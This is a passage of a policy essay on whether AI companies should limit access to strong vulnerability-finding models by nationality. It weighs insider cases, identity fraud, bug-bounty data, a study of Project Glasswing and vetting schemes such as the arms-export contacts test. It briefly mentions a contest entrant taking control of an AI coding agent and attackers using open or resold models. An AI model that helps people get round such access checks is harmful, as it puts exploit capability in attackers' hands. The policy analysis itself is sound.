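Even if the figures are exactly right, the crime is rare. A rule against everyone born in China would have excluded roughly 400,000 people a year for each spy the authorities later identified. This comparison somewhat understates the case for such a rule, because most of those people had no access to anything worth stealing, and the rate of spying must be higher among those who did. Nowrasteh concludes that the danger justifies excluding individuals who pose a threat but not banning travel or immigration from China.

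Neither set of figures measures how often security researchers of different nationalities attack systems without permission, which is what an AI company needs to know. Stealing documents for a government is a different crime from breaking into a stranger's server for money, and people may commit the two for different reasons.

### Insiders with excellent credentials

Peter Williams stole eight components over three years from his employer, Trenchant, a company that finds zero-days and sells tools for exploiting them to Five Eyes governments. In April 2022 he used a false name to contact a Russian company that buys such tools and advertises the Russian government as a customer, and he signed contracts to sell it the components for about $4 million. He would have looked like an ideal applicant for a trusted access programme, because he is Australian and had worked for his country's signals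 intelligence agency before joining Trenchant.

*The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, by the journalist Kim Zetter in Zero Day, reconstructs the case from court documents. Williams moved to Washington on a visa in 2023 and became Trenchant's general manager in October 2024. That month the FBI warned the company that some of its code had reached a foreign broker. Williams oversaw the internal inquiry, and Trenchant fired one of his subordinates. He sent the last component days before he met FBI agents about their investigation.

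Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of stealing trade secrets. On 24 February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. He admitted that the thefts had cost his employer $35 million. The court later set restitution at $10 million, Zero Day reports, and he will probably face deportation after his release.

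A rule admitting only American citizens would have kept Williams out, so its supporters can fairly cite his case. A rule admitting citizens of all Five Eyes countries would have let him in. His nationality has no obvious connection with his motive. Prosecutors said he wanted a richer life, although he had earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant during the same period. His family described depression, overwork and money worries.

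Americans whose job was to help victims of cybercrime have committed a similar betrayal. The Record's *Cyber incident responders who carried out ransomware attacks given 4-year sentences* reports that Ryan Goldberg of Georgia worked for Sygnia, which responds to computer attacks, and Kevin Martin of Texas negotiated with extortionists for clients of DigitalMint. In 2023 they joined Angelo Martino of Florida in using BlackCat, ransomware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. They agreed to give its operators a fifth of the proceeds. One victim paid about $1.2 million, and the attackers leaked patient data from a doctor's office.

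The Department of Justice's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced* announced four-year prison terms for Goldberg and Martin on 30 April 2026. Martino received 70 months in July. He had also sold BlackCat's operators the negotiating positions of five of his employer's clients, according to the department's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*. Goldberg had fled abroad, and the FBI followed him through ten countries, so his American nationality did not keep him within easy reach of an American court.

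An AI company would have had good reason to approve all three men before their crimes came to light, since the typical uses of Anthropic's lowest tier include responding to attacks. These cases show that access and greed are enough to lead to misuse, but the cases of one Australian and three men living in the United States cannot show which nationality is riskier, and a reader could find plenty of foreign examples in newspapers.

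### Stolen American identities

A nationality rule also has to work on people who lie about who they are. North Korean IT workers have systematically posed as Americans when applying for remote jobs.

In July 2024 KnowBe4, a company that trains office workers to recognise online fraud, disclosed that it had hired a North Korean as a software engineer. He had used an American's stolen identity and an altered photograph. He passed four video interviews and a background check, which found nothing wrong because the American had a clean record. KnowBe4 noticed only when the laptop it had sent him began loading malicious software. A year later a judge sentenced Christina Chapman of Arizona to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Koreans get work at more than 300 American companies. She kept the companies' laptops running in her home so the workers appeared to be in the United States.

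A citizens-only rule can make this kind of fraud more worthwhile, because American documents would then give access that most of the world is denied. Applied as written, the rule would exclude the Indian researcher who showed her own passport and admit a North Korean with a convincing set of American documents.

AI companies' identity checks may be harder to fool than KnowBe4's hiring process was, because they ask for a physical document and sometimes a live selfie. Someone who passes them with a stolen identity can also get through other kinds of vetting, since a stolen American identity may come with a clean record. Such fraud is a reason to check identity well under any system, and it weakens a nationality rule most when the company does little other vetting.

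Governments have sometimes missed false histories even in people they investigated. The Washington Times (2008) reported on an earlier PERSEREC study of 11 recent American spies. Nine had security clearances, and three of those nine had hidden parts of their past, invented identities or used false documents when they applied.

### An invented example with 10,000 applicants

Even if nationality strongly predicted misuse, it might still be a poor way to choose whom to admit, as a calculation with invented numbers can show.

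Suppose a company receives 10,000 applications for a security tool, 3,000 from citizens and 7,000 from foreigners. If 0.1 per cent of the citizens and 0.5 per cent of the foreigners would misuse the tool, the applicants include 38 misusers (3 citizens and 35 foreigners) and 9,962 legitimate applicants. The foreigners are five times as likely to misuse it, close to the ratio in Nowrasteh's figures.

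The company could ban foreigners, check every applicant individually, or ban foreigners and check the citizens. The check would catch 80 per cent of misusers and wrongly reject 5 per cent of legitimate applicants.

| Policy | Misusers stopped | Legitimate applicants excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Ban foreigners | 35 of 38 | 6,965 of 9,962 |
| Check everyone | About 30 of 38 | About 498 of 9,962 |
| Ban foreigners and check citizens | About 37 of 38 | About 7,115 of 9,962 |

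The ban stops about five more misusers than the individual check, but it excludes about 6,500 more people who would have used the tool properly, or roughly 1,400 for each extra misuser stopped.

Whether that is too many depends on how much damage a misuser can do. If one misuser could shut down a country's hospitals, while most of the legitimate applicants would only have found minor flaws, the ban could be justified. It would be very hard to justify for a tool that saves defenders a few hours of routine work and gives attackers about the same advantage.

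The comparison also depends on how much the two groups differ in risk. The ban stops more misusers than the check only if foreigners make up over 80 per cent of all misusers, which, with this mix of applicants, means they would have to be more than about 1.7 times as risky as citizens. If both groups were equally risky, the ban would stop about 27 of the 38 misusers and the check would still stop about 30. False documents would also make the ban less effective. If 10 of the 35 foreign misusers passed as citizens, the ban would stop only 25.

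The check's accuracy is the assumption most open to doubt. If an individual check caught more than 92 per cent of misusers, it would beat the ban on both counts. If it caught only 20 per cent, it would stop about eight people, and the ban would look much better. Nobody has published an accuracy figure for the checks that AI companies use, and the assumed 80 per cent may be too high for a spy with a carefully prepared background.

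The check could also fail completely for people under legal compulsion, because it looks for signs of bad intent and they may have none. Suppose 20 of the 35 foreign misusers are among 500 applicants who live where the government can demand their findings, and the check catches none of those 20. It would then stop only about 14 of the 38 misusers, while the ban would stop 35.

The company could solve that problem without banning all 7,000 foreigners by excluding the 500 because of where they live and checking everyone else. This would stop about 34 misusers, almost as many as the full ban, and turn away about 950 legitimate applicants instead of 6,965. However, the 480 honest people among the 500 would be denied access because of their government's laws, and the company would have to know where its applicants really live, which a determined user can hide.

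## Where vulnerability researchers come from and what excluding them costs

The harm from a nationality rule depends on how many capable researchers it turns away and what they would have found with the tool. Nobody keeps a register of vulnerability researchers, but companies that pay researchers for flaws publish some figures about them. Those figures mostly show where the researchers live, which is only a rough guide to their citizenship.

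### Who earns money from finding flaws

Microsoft paid more than $20 million to 562 researchers in 64 countries between July 2025 and June 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges*. A year earlier, Microsoft (2025) counted 344 researchers in 59 countries. Some of the growth came from Microsoft's decision to start paying for flaws in open-source and third-party code. Google paid 747 researchers in 2025, according to heise online's *Google*, and more than 600 people in 68 countries in 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Paid $10m in Bug Bounties to Security Researchers in 2023*. Both companies pay researchers in many countries, but these totals don't show how much of the work comes from the United States.

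Google's older figures list its top countries for 2015 as the United Kingdom, Poland, Russia, the United States, Romania, Brazil, Germany, Israel, Ukraine and Sweden. Only two of the ten belong to the Five Eyes. In 2016, India ranked third by number of paid researchers, according to Google (2017), and Asia accounted for 70 per cent of the rewards for flaws in Android. The number of Indian researchers sending reports had grown by about 40 per cent, which is too little to explain India's rise from outside the top ten, so the two lists probably rank countries by different measures.

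Reward figures leave out people who report flaws without pay and employees who find flaws in their own company's code. They also leave out some countries, because Google's *Bonus Awards Rules* bar rewards to anyone in a sanctioned territory, such as Iran or Cuba.

Bounty platforms, which run reward programmes for other companies, have published breakdowns of their researchers by country. GBHackers reports figures, apparently from 2018, for HackerOne, one of the largest platforms: 23 per cent of its members were from India and 20 per cent from the United States. The next largest shares were from Russia, with 6 per cent, and Pakistan and the United Kingdom, with 4 per cent each. A rival platform, Bugcrowd, surveyed 3,493 researchers from 109 countries in 2020, and 34 per cent were from India. SC Magazine's report on the survey, *India surpasses U.S., others in number of ethical hackers*, gives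 two conflicting figures for Americans, 26 per cent and 10 per cent.

In membership counts, a student who has never found a flaw counts as much as someone who finds flaws for a living. The Five Eyes countries do somewhat better in rankings by income. HackerOne's *Hacker Powered Security Report 2019* (2019) named the United States, India, Russia, Canada and Germany as the countries whose researchers earned the most.

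Contest results cover only elite researchers. At Pwn2Own in Berlin in May 2026, researchers won $1,298,250 for 47 previously unknown flaws, according to the organisers' announcement, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026). The winning team, DEVCORE, which Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Closes With $1.3 Million in Zero-Day Payouts* identifies as Taiwanese, took $505,000. STARLabs SG, from Singapore, came second with $242,500, so two Asian teams won 58 per cent of the money.

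Their targets were products that American companies and agencies use every day. A member of DEVCORE combined two flaws to break into Microsoft's SharePoint software, which hackers had attacked widely the year before. Satoki Tsuji of the Japanese company Ikotas Labs took control of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Gibson (2026), in *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own*, reports that the organisers awarded a similar sum in Ireland in October for 98 flaws in products that again included AI coding agents.

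Contest results are limited evidence of where vulnerability researchers come from. One lucky week can change a result, and a single exploit earned STARLabs SG $200,000 in Berlin. A team's home country also does not establish its members' citizenship. STAR Labs' *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* lists five people on the runner-up team, who could hold different passports. Researchers in China are largely missing from the results because China's police ministry bans travel to foreign contests.

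### How many people a citizenship rule would admit

Going by the HackerOne figures, a US-only rule would have admitted roughly 20 per cent of the members, and adding the United Kingdom would have raised that to 24 per cent. Canada, Australia and New Zealand were not among the top five countries, so each had at most 4 per cent. Together with the US and UK, they had between 24 and 36 per cent. The lower half of that range is more likely, since New Zealand has only about five million people and is very unlikely to have had as many members as Britain.

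| Measure | US-only rule | Five Eyes-only rule |
|---|---|---|
| HackerOne members, about 2018 | 20% | 24–36% |
| Bugcrowd survey, 2020 | 10% or 26% | At least the US share |
| Prize money at Pwn2Own Berlin, 2026 | At most 42% | At most 42% |

A US-only rule would admit perhaps a fifth of the world's bug hunters, and a Five Eyes rule perhaps between a quarter and a third. These are rough guesses based on old data, and the shares may have fallen if the Indian community has kept growing faster than the American one. They would be higher if measured by income instead of headcount. Most of these figures count an Indian citizen working as an engineer in Texas as American, although a citizenship rule would exclude her.

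If applicants to an AI company's programme resembled HackerOne's members, a US-only rule would exclude about 80% of them. The two groups may differ, because applicants need a paid account and, at OpenAI, a security key.

A higher figure sometimes comes up in the debate about foreign staff at AI companies. Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated in July 2023. The estimate covers a different group, people who build models and already work in the United States, and the 70 per cent includes naturalised citizens and Americans who studied abroad. It gives some idea of how badly a ban could disrupt an AI company's staff, but is weak evidence of who finds flaws in software.

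### What access to Mythos did for large companies

Headcounts do not measure how much a strong model would have helped the people left out. The best evidence on the value of access comes from *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), a study of Project Glasswing. Mosk, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, collected all 176,384 entries published in the CVE catalogue between January 2024 and October 2026 and added 720 flaws that appear only in China's national database.

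His treated group has 13 members: Anthropic, its 11 launch partners and IBM, which joined in May 2026. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese companies, from Huawei and Lenovo to makers of cheap routers. Anthropic's rules had barred them since September 2025, so none could have received Claude Mythos Preview at any point. He compares the six months before the April launch with the six months after it, using this equation:

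log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access + error

N is the number of flaws in a company's products that became public in a given month. The firm effect absorbs lasting differences between companies, such as Microsoft publishing far more than Xiaomi, and the month effect absorbs changes that affected every company at once. "Access" is 1 for a company that has the model that month and 0 otherwise, so β measures how much faster disclosures grew at the companies with access. The estimate of β is 0.784, which means disclosures multiplied by about 2.2 relative to the Chinese companies, because the equation uses logarithms. For a typical Glasswing company, which had published 29 flaws a month, that is about 36 more.

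| Outcome | Change at Glasswing companies | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed | Up about 120% | 267 Chinese companies |
| Flaws disclosed | Up about 90% | 27 larger or better-known Chinese companies |
| Flaws disclosed, to May 2026 only | Up about 40% | 26 large non-Chinese companies |
| High-impact flaws disclosed | Up about 150% | 267 Chinese companies |
| Share of flaws exploited within a month | Down about two thirds | Chinese companies |
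| Number of flaws exploited within three months | No detectable change | 26 large non-Chinese companies |

The comparison with Russia adds almost nothing because few Russian companies publish in the CVE catalogue. The nine in the sample contributed only ten flaws, so including them did not change the estimate.

Several checks suggest that the model caused much of the increase. When Mosk pretended that the launch had happened a year earlier, he found no effect. Dropping any one of the 13 companies made little difference. The median time between reserving a catalogue number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, so the companies were not simply publishing old reports. Flaws credited to a company's own staff rose from about 4 a month to 32.

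The size of the effect is less certain. The 40 per cent increase comes from comparing the Glasswing members with companies such as Oracle, Intel and SAP, which resemble them more closely than a Chinese router maker does. That comparison has to stop in May, before Anthropic expanded the programme, so it covers only the first two months of access and is statistically weaker. The larger estimate covers more time but compares companies that differ in size and disclose flaws under different laws.

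More disclosures could have helped attackers, who read the same catalogue. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 per cent of the Glasswing companies' flaws within a month of publication. After it, that share fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese companies. The number of exploited flaws did not change, so the smaller share does not mean there were fewer attacks. If attackers exploit two of a company's 100 published flaws, and still exploit two when the company publishes 200, the share halves even though the number of exploited flaws is the same.

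Mosk calls the decline suggestive rather than established. Exploitation is rare, and investigators notice attacks on Chinese products a median of 175 days after publication, so a one-month comparison is fragile. His safer finding is that attackers apparently did not use the additional flaws, at least in the first three months. The companies also fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, and Linux distributions such as Debian and Ubuntu were no slower to pass the fixes on to their users.

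### Outside researchers moved to other code

Independent researchers had no access to Mythos during the study, whatever their nationality. Mosk followed 7,237 people and teams outside the Glasswing companies who were credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024. He worked out how much of each one's 2024 work concerned the Glasswing companies' code, then counted their monthly credits until September 2026.

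After the launch, outside researchers who had worked only on that code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws in it, relative to researchers who had never worked on it, and about two and a half times as many flaws in the code of other companies outside China. They were as likely as before to publish something in a given month, so they did not leave the field. They seem to have moved to software where they were not competing with a company's own staff and a much stronger model.

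Outside reports to the Glasswing companies roughly tripled in total, despite the 57 per cent decline among researchers who had specialised in their code. Most of the increase came from people with no credits in 2024. For a specialist, the decline means about one fewer flaw in that code every two years, because most people publish rarely. Some of the decline may also continue a drift that began in 2025. Credits measure results, so they cannot show whether someone now works longer hours to find the same number of flaws.

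### From companies to foreign individuals

The study does not show that excluding foreigners halves what they find, because Anthropic gave access to companies and not to people of particular nationalities. An American freelancer in Ohio and an Indian one in Bengaluru were both excluded, while a foreign engineer on Google's security team could presumably use the model. The companies Anthropic picked were also not a random sample, since much of the world depends on their software and they had large security teams that could turn a list of suspected flaws into patches.

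An independent researcher would probably gain less from the same model, because she often cannot see the source code of the product she is testing, and she cannot repair it herself. But she may look at software that no large company is checking. The specialists in Mosk's study moved towards such software, so a ban on foreign individuals would deny the strongest tools to many of the people examining it. Anthropic opened Mythos models to individuals in October 2026, just after Mosk's figures end, so later data may show how much those individuals gain.

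The 7,237 outside researchers each found an average of 0.16 flaws a month before the launch, or about 1,160 in total. Suppose that 70 per cent of them live outside the Five Eyes, as in the HackerOne estimate above, and that a strong model would raise their output by a tenth, which is an invented figure. Excluding them would then mean about 80 fewer flaws found each month. If the model doubled their output, as it roughly did for the Glasswing companies, the loss would be about 800 a month. Many of the missing flaws would be minor, since a good part of the catalogue concerns website plugins and small web applications.

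The study covers the exclusion of whole companies in more detail. A Chinese router maker has customers in many countries, but its engineers had only weaker models to search its code for flaws. A supplier in a friendly country would face the same disadvantage if it had to wait for stronger models. The main difference is that its government would probably not demand to see the flaws it found.

### Do Chinese and open models make exclusion pointless?

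Excluding people may achieve little if they can easily get something almost as good. The security experts who protested against the June order argued this, writing that Chinese models were "only months behind the best American models". Ortutay (2026), in *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI*, also quotes their view that Mythos was good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Some of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them on their own computers, where no company checks who is using them.

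Government testers have measured the gap. ExploitBench, a test that the Commerce Department's AI testers at CAISI use, asks a model to write working exploits in a controlled setting and gives it a score for the attack goals it reaches. Mosk collects these results:

| Model | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 |
| GLM-5.2, the Chinese company Z.ai's open model | 21.4 |

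The UK AI Security Institute instead measured the gap in time, and found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4, another Chinese model, performed on security tasks like American models released four to seven months earlier. The two results are compatible, because models were improving so fast that one released a few months after a model scoring 21 could score more than twice as high. The experts were therefore right that the gap was a matter of months. Their claim that Mythos was nothing unique fits less well with its score, which was 40 per cent above that of the next model in the table. All these figures are for models from the first half of 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger ones.

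Researchers can switch models. Ortutay reports that many of those who signed the experts' letter already used other commercial models and open-source ones for security audits and training. Bugcrowd (2026) reports that 82 per cent of the researchers it covered use AI. Neither source shows how many people replaced Claude with a Chinese model because of a nationality rule, and the June order lasted only 18 days, which gave them little time to change their habits. Researchers who did switch could still work but would probably miss some of the harder flaws.

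Attackers have also switched models, or never needed the best ones. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. A nationality rule has no effect on a downloaded model. It also does little about resold access, because the company sees the passport of the person who opened the account, not the person using it.

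The agency's finding still leaves a reason for exclusion. The agency described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and said good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. Open models thus seem to have made familiar attacks easier to run in large numbers. If a frontier model could help someone invent a new kind of attack, keeping it from that person would still have some value.

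A lead of a few months can also be valuable to defenders. The Glasswing companies disclosed more flaws within the first months of access, and attackers do not seem to have used the additional ones. Defenders also need time to fix what they find. Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about a month, most of which they had not yet disclosed. If attackers had received the same model on the same day, they could have looked for those flaws while the companies were still writing patches. A lag of four to seven months from the April launch would have ended between August and November 2026, though open models may have needed longer to match an advance as large as Mythos.

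But a lead helps only the defenders who can use the better model while it lasts. If a German hospital supplier or an Indian maintainer of a widely used program has to wait until open models catch up, they get the ability at the same time as criminals. In the meantime, their customers benefit only from the patches that other companies write. The value of a lead is therefore a good reason to exclude likely attackers, but not foreign defenders.

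Admitting more people also puts the lead at risk, because each new user adds an account that a thief could steal or a rival could use to train a competing model. The faster the company can tell foreign defenders apart from attackers, the more of the lead those defenders can use. If a check takes three months and the lead lasts four, an approved researcher has one month to find a flaw and get someone to fix it.

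## Vetting individuals without a nationality rule

A company that stops vetting applicants by nationality still needs another way to vet them. American arms-export law has provided one since 2011, but only for foreign companies, governments and international organisations that employ people of several nationalities.

### The substantive contacts test

Suppose a British defence firm is licensed to receive unclassified American technical data and hires the Indian researcher in Leeds. Under the ordinary arms rules, the firm may need separate approval to show her the data because she is an Indian citizen. eCFR's *§ 126.18 Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees* removes that requirement if the firm has effective procedures to stop the data reaching unauthorised people or uses. The firm can meet this condition either by requiring a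 security clearance from the British government, or by screening her for "substantive contacts" with certain countries and having her sign a non-disclosure agreement.

According to the State Department's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the rule, a clearance at any level is enough. The screening route does not need a government's help at all. The firm has to look for:

- regular travel to a listed country;
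- recent or continuing contact with its agents, brokers or nationals;
- continued allegiance to it;
- business relationships with people from it;
- a home there;
- a salary or other regular payments from it;
- any other conduct that suggests a risk of diversion.

Under the regulation, nationality alone does not bar access. But the firm must presume an employee is a risk if she has substantive contacts with people from the countries under the strictest arms ban, unless the State Department decides otherwise. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), those countries were Belarus, Burma, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Venezuela.

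State Department guidance, *Implementation Considerations* (2011), includes 17 sample questions on topics such as foreign passports, relatives who work for a government, and whether anyone has ever asked the employee for controlled data. The guidance treats full disclosure as the most basic requirement and leaves the employer to weigh the answers. An engineer who visits her mother in Tehran every spring does not fail automatically, but the firm should find out what her mother does and whom else she meets there. If the engineer herself once worked for the Iranian government, that would generally disqualify her.

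The employer makes these judgements itself and should consult the State Department only as a last resort. It must keep its screening records for five years and give them to the department if it requests them for law enforcement. The American exporter does not have to confirm that the foreign firm has a screening plan.

The Department of State's *30-Day Notice of Proposed Information Collection* (2026) estimates that 10,000 organisations spend 10 hours each on the required plans and records. This is good evidence that ordinary employers can run such a test, but it does not show that the test catches spies, because the notice does not count the people employers refused or the leaks they missed.

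When the Department of State wrote the rule, one commenter wanted to keep judging people by nationality or place of birth and cited the prosecutions of Chi Mak, Greg Chung and Noshir Gowadia. The department replied in *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2011) that all three were naturalised US citizens, so the change would not have affected their cases, and that all three would have failed the contacts test. The first reply is convincing. The second is easier to make in hindsight, because a spy can leave his contacts off the form before investigators uncover them.

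Section 126.18 still includes a separate exemption based on nationality. Employees who are nationals only of NATO or European Union countries, Australia, Japan, New Zealand or Switzerland can receive the data without any screening for contacts. Read literally, the regulation allows a firm to use the screening route only where local law prevents it from using this exemption. But the State Department's published answers let a firm screen all its foreign employees if it preferred. Many of the 32 parties that commented on the proposed rule in 2010 complained that the older nationality rules conflicted with foreign human rights laws.

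The test would be hard to copy for access to AI tools, mainly because it depends on an employer, which an independent researcher doesn't have. The department refused to extend it to universities, and accepted contractors only if they worked full time and exclusively for the firm, on its premises and under its direction. It reasoned that a company has an interest in screening its permanent staff carefully and bears more legal responsibility for what they do.

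### Technology control plans and graduated vetting

American companies with foreign staff usually describe their screening in a technology control plan. According to Just Security, BIS looks for six elements in such a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

A badly worded technology control plan can impose a citizenship rule that the law does not. Tennessee Tech's *Export Control Technology Control Plan Template* correctly states that permanent residents are not foreign persons, but then tells staff to keep controlled material from "unlicensed non-U.S. citizens", which would include a colleague with a green card.

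Just Security proposed in July 2026 that AI companies adapt these plans for their own foreign employees and increase the vetting with the harm that each person could do:

| What the employee can do | Proposed vetting |
|---|---|
| Most jobs | Check of immigration status and government restricted lists |
| Query unreleased models, or test models for help with cyberattacks or weapons | Review of substantive contacts |
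| Copy model weights or switch off safeguards | Stricter review, which could use a detailed questionnaire, continuing checks and the criteria for US clearances |

Under the proposal, companies would still check who is a US person and apply for a licence when a foreign employee needed controlled technology. Its advantage over a ban is that most foreign employees could keep working after a quick check, and only a few would face a long investigation.

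The government has offered to help with such vetting. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued a week before the June order against Anthropic, directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and intelligence leaders to form partnerships with willing companies within 120 days. The partnerships are meant to protect advanced models from theft and from rivals who would train copies on the models' answers, and they may include "assisting with personnel vetting." The memorandum does not mention vetting customers.

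Just Security suggests that the government could keep sensitive intelligence to itself and send the company only a recommendation. This would also ease a problem with California law. An employer there that commissions an outside investigation of a job applicant must describe the inquiry to her, get her written permission and let her request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation concerned with economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these duties can prevent checks for foreign influence.

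An employee cannot correct a mistake in a vetting recommendation, such as officials confusing her with someone of the same name, if she never sees the reasons for it. Rejected applicants for US clearances normally get written reasons, and a foreign employee who could lose her job deserves something similar.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts. It also lists vetting people for access to sensitive AI capabilities as a priority, but not among its top ten.

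### From employees to outside researchers

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) covers a situation closer to the independent researcher's. Its subject is outside evaluators, who test AI models for safety and security and may need to see parts of a model that customers never see. The report, which Google supported, draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts.

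One proposal rates the risks of each kind of access and matches controls to them, including vetting, logs of each session, physical security keys and credentials that expire automatically. It also recommends agreements on how evaluators disclose their findings, with legal protection for good-faith research.

In their ratings, sending questions to a model and reading its answers is among the least risky kinds of access, and changing the model's internal workings is the riskiest. But most of their risk categories concern harm to the model itself, such as theft or tampering. A bug hunter only sends questions, but the answers could endanger other people's computers, so her access may need more care than these ratings suggest. One of their proposed controls sets an evaluator's access by "clearance or scope of evaluation". If a company took "clearance" to mean a government clearance, it would bring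 back the citizenship rule.

Differential access, a broader approach, gives defenders stronger security tools than the general public gets and tightens the checks as the tools become more dangerous. For instance, a developer could give vetted researchers help with exploits but keep its most dangerous system in-house and use it to test other organisations' defences. Independent researchers are hard to fit into this approach because they are numerous and nobody supervises them, so a worried company would probably cut off their access first.

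A scheme for them therefore has to replace some of what an employer provides. AI companies, bug bounty platforms and export lawyers already use most of the parts it would need.

### Identity and a record of findings

The AI company first has to know that an applicant is a real person whose access it has not already revoked, and it does not need her nationality for that. A contractor could examine her passport, residence permit or refugee travel document, compare the photo with her face, screen her against sanctions lists and tell the company only whether she had passed.

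Someone with a convincing stolen identity could still pass vetting. Occasional unannounced face checks would make it harder to share or sell an approved account, but they would not expose someone who had used false documents from the start.

Next, the researcher would show flaws that software makers have credited to her. Reviewers can check this evidence wherever she lives, because they can reproduce her demonstrations themselves. A few credits mainly show skill, but several years of reporting serious flaws to the people who could fix them also suggest that she is trustworthy, since she could have sold those flaws to criminals and apparently did not. Even a long record is imperfect evidence, as the Australian executive who sold his employer's hacking tools to a Russian broker had an excellent career until then.

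Strictly requiring a record of past findings would exclude many useful newcomers, since most of the growth in outside reports to the Glasswing companies after April 2026 came from people with no credited findings in 2024. The company could let newcomers start in its own test environment, which would contain copies of open-source programs and have no connection to other people's systems. After a few confirmed findings there, they could apply for ordinary access. The company would have to pay for computers and reviewers, and it would have to ignore trivial findings so that applicants couldn't qualify by collecting them.

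A list of the security flaws an applicant is credited with finding does not reveal a criminal conviction or a past job with an intelligence service. Where police records are unreliable or dangerous to request, the company could accept substitutes, as Canadian officials do for clearances, or keep the applicant on a lower tier until she had built a history with the company. That would be unfair to some honest applicants, but they could overcome the disadvantage through their work, which they could not do under a nationality rule.

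### Vouching

An incident response team, an employer or the maintainer of a program could vouch for a researcher. Anthropic already accepts a testing firm's membership of FIRST, the association of incident response teams, as evidence.

Vouching favours people with good connections. A self-taught researcher in Kathmandu may not know anyone a reviewer in San Francisco would recognise. Some sponsors also have other loyalties. China's national response team, for example, shares vulnerability reports with the Ministry of State Security.

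Vouching should therefore strengthen an application but never be required. Maintainers are especially useful sponsors because they can vouch for a researcher they have never met if her reports helped them fix their code. The company could limit how many people each sponsor supports and stop accepting recommendations from careless sponsors. Holding sponsors responsible for everything a researcher later did would go too far, because they would then recommend only their friends.

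### Questions about ties to governments

The arms-export questionnaire needs changes before an AI company could use it. Questions about holidays and foreign friends make some sense for missile designs, but a company selling a security tool mainly needs to know who could get hold of what the user finds. It could put four questions to every applicant:

- Does any law or contract require you to give a government your findings before someone has fixed the flaw?
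- Does a government, or a company that sells exploits to governments, pay you?
- Has anyone pressed you to hand over findings or lend them your account?
- Where do you live and work?

These questions apply to Americans too. Someone in Virginia who sells unpatched flaws to a US agency would have to declare those sales, as would someone in Dubai who sells them to a broker.

Questions about ties can exclude nearly as many people as a nationality rule. Suppose 100 Iranians living in Germany apply and 90 of them regularly phone relatives in Iran. A passport rule would exclude all 100, and a reviewer who rejected everyone in contact with Iranian nationals would exclude 90. The presumption in section 126.18 could lead a cautious reviewer to do this, although the Department of State wrote in 2011 that it did not intend to deny access because of family contacts that posed no risk of diversion.

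A company could reduce this danger by disregarding applicants' relatives unless there were signs of pressure or a relative held a relevant official post. If an answer raised concern, the company could ask more questions or offer a lower tier of access before refusing. It could also compare refusal rates among people with similar records from different countries. The contractor that checked applicants' documents could hold the nationality data and report only totals, so that reviewers would not see individuals' nationalities.

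The questions would catch few spies, because spies will lie. They would be better at identifying honest people with legal obligations to a government. An engineer in Shanghai, for example, may have no reason to hide her employer's duty to report flaws to the government. A false answer would also give the company a clear reason to remove someone later.

### Limits, logs and removal

The company could limit the damage from a bad decision by giving researchers only the help their task needs. For the suspicious image file, the model could first confirm on the researcher's own machine that the program malfunctions. If the maintainer wanted more proof, the model could write a demonstration that opens a harmless program, such as a calculator, but leave out the code for spreading or hiding an attack. Anyone testing a hospital's network would need the hospital's permission. Access could expire when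 the project ended.

These limits cannot be exact. The same image-handling code may run in a phone and a hospital scanner, and a skilled attacker could turn the harmless demonstration into a working attack. But the attacker would have to do that work himself, and the maintainer would have what she needs to fix the flaw.

Logs would help the company notice if an approved researcher began probing a bank without permission, but they would not show what she did after copying an exploit to her own computer. They would also contain details of unpatched flaws, which thieves would want and a court could order the company to disclose. A researcher in Leeds might worry about the US government reading her work, just as Anthropic worries about the Chinese government. Hurel and colleagues recommend policies for how evaluators store and retain transcripts, and a company that logs researchers' work needs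 equally strict policies for its logs.

Penalties are weakest across borders. An American company can close an account in Bengaluru in minutes, but a lawsuit there could take years and the local police might not be interested. For most tools, a researcher who has spent months earning access has a good reason to avoid losing it. AI companies could strengthen this penalty by sharing the names of people they have removed for confirmed misuse. But one company's mistake could then get someone banned by all of them, so anyone on the list would need to see the evidence and be able to appeal to someone outside the company.

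If a single misuse of a tool could be catastrophic, closing the user's account afterwards is too weak a penalty. Whether applicants are American or foreign, the company should keep the tool in an environment it controls.

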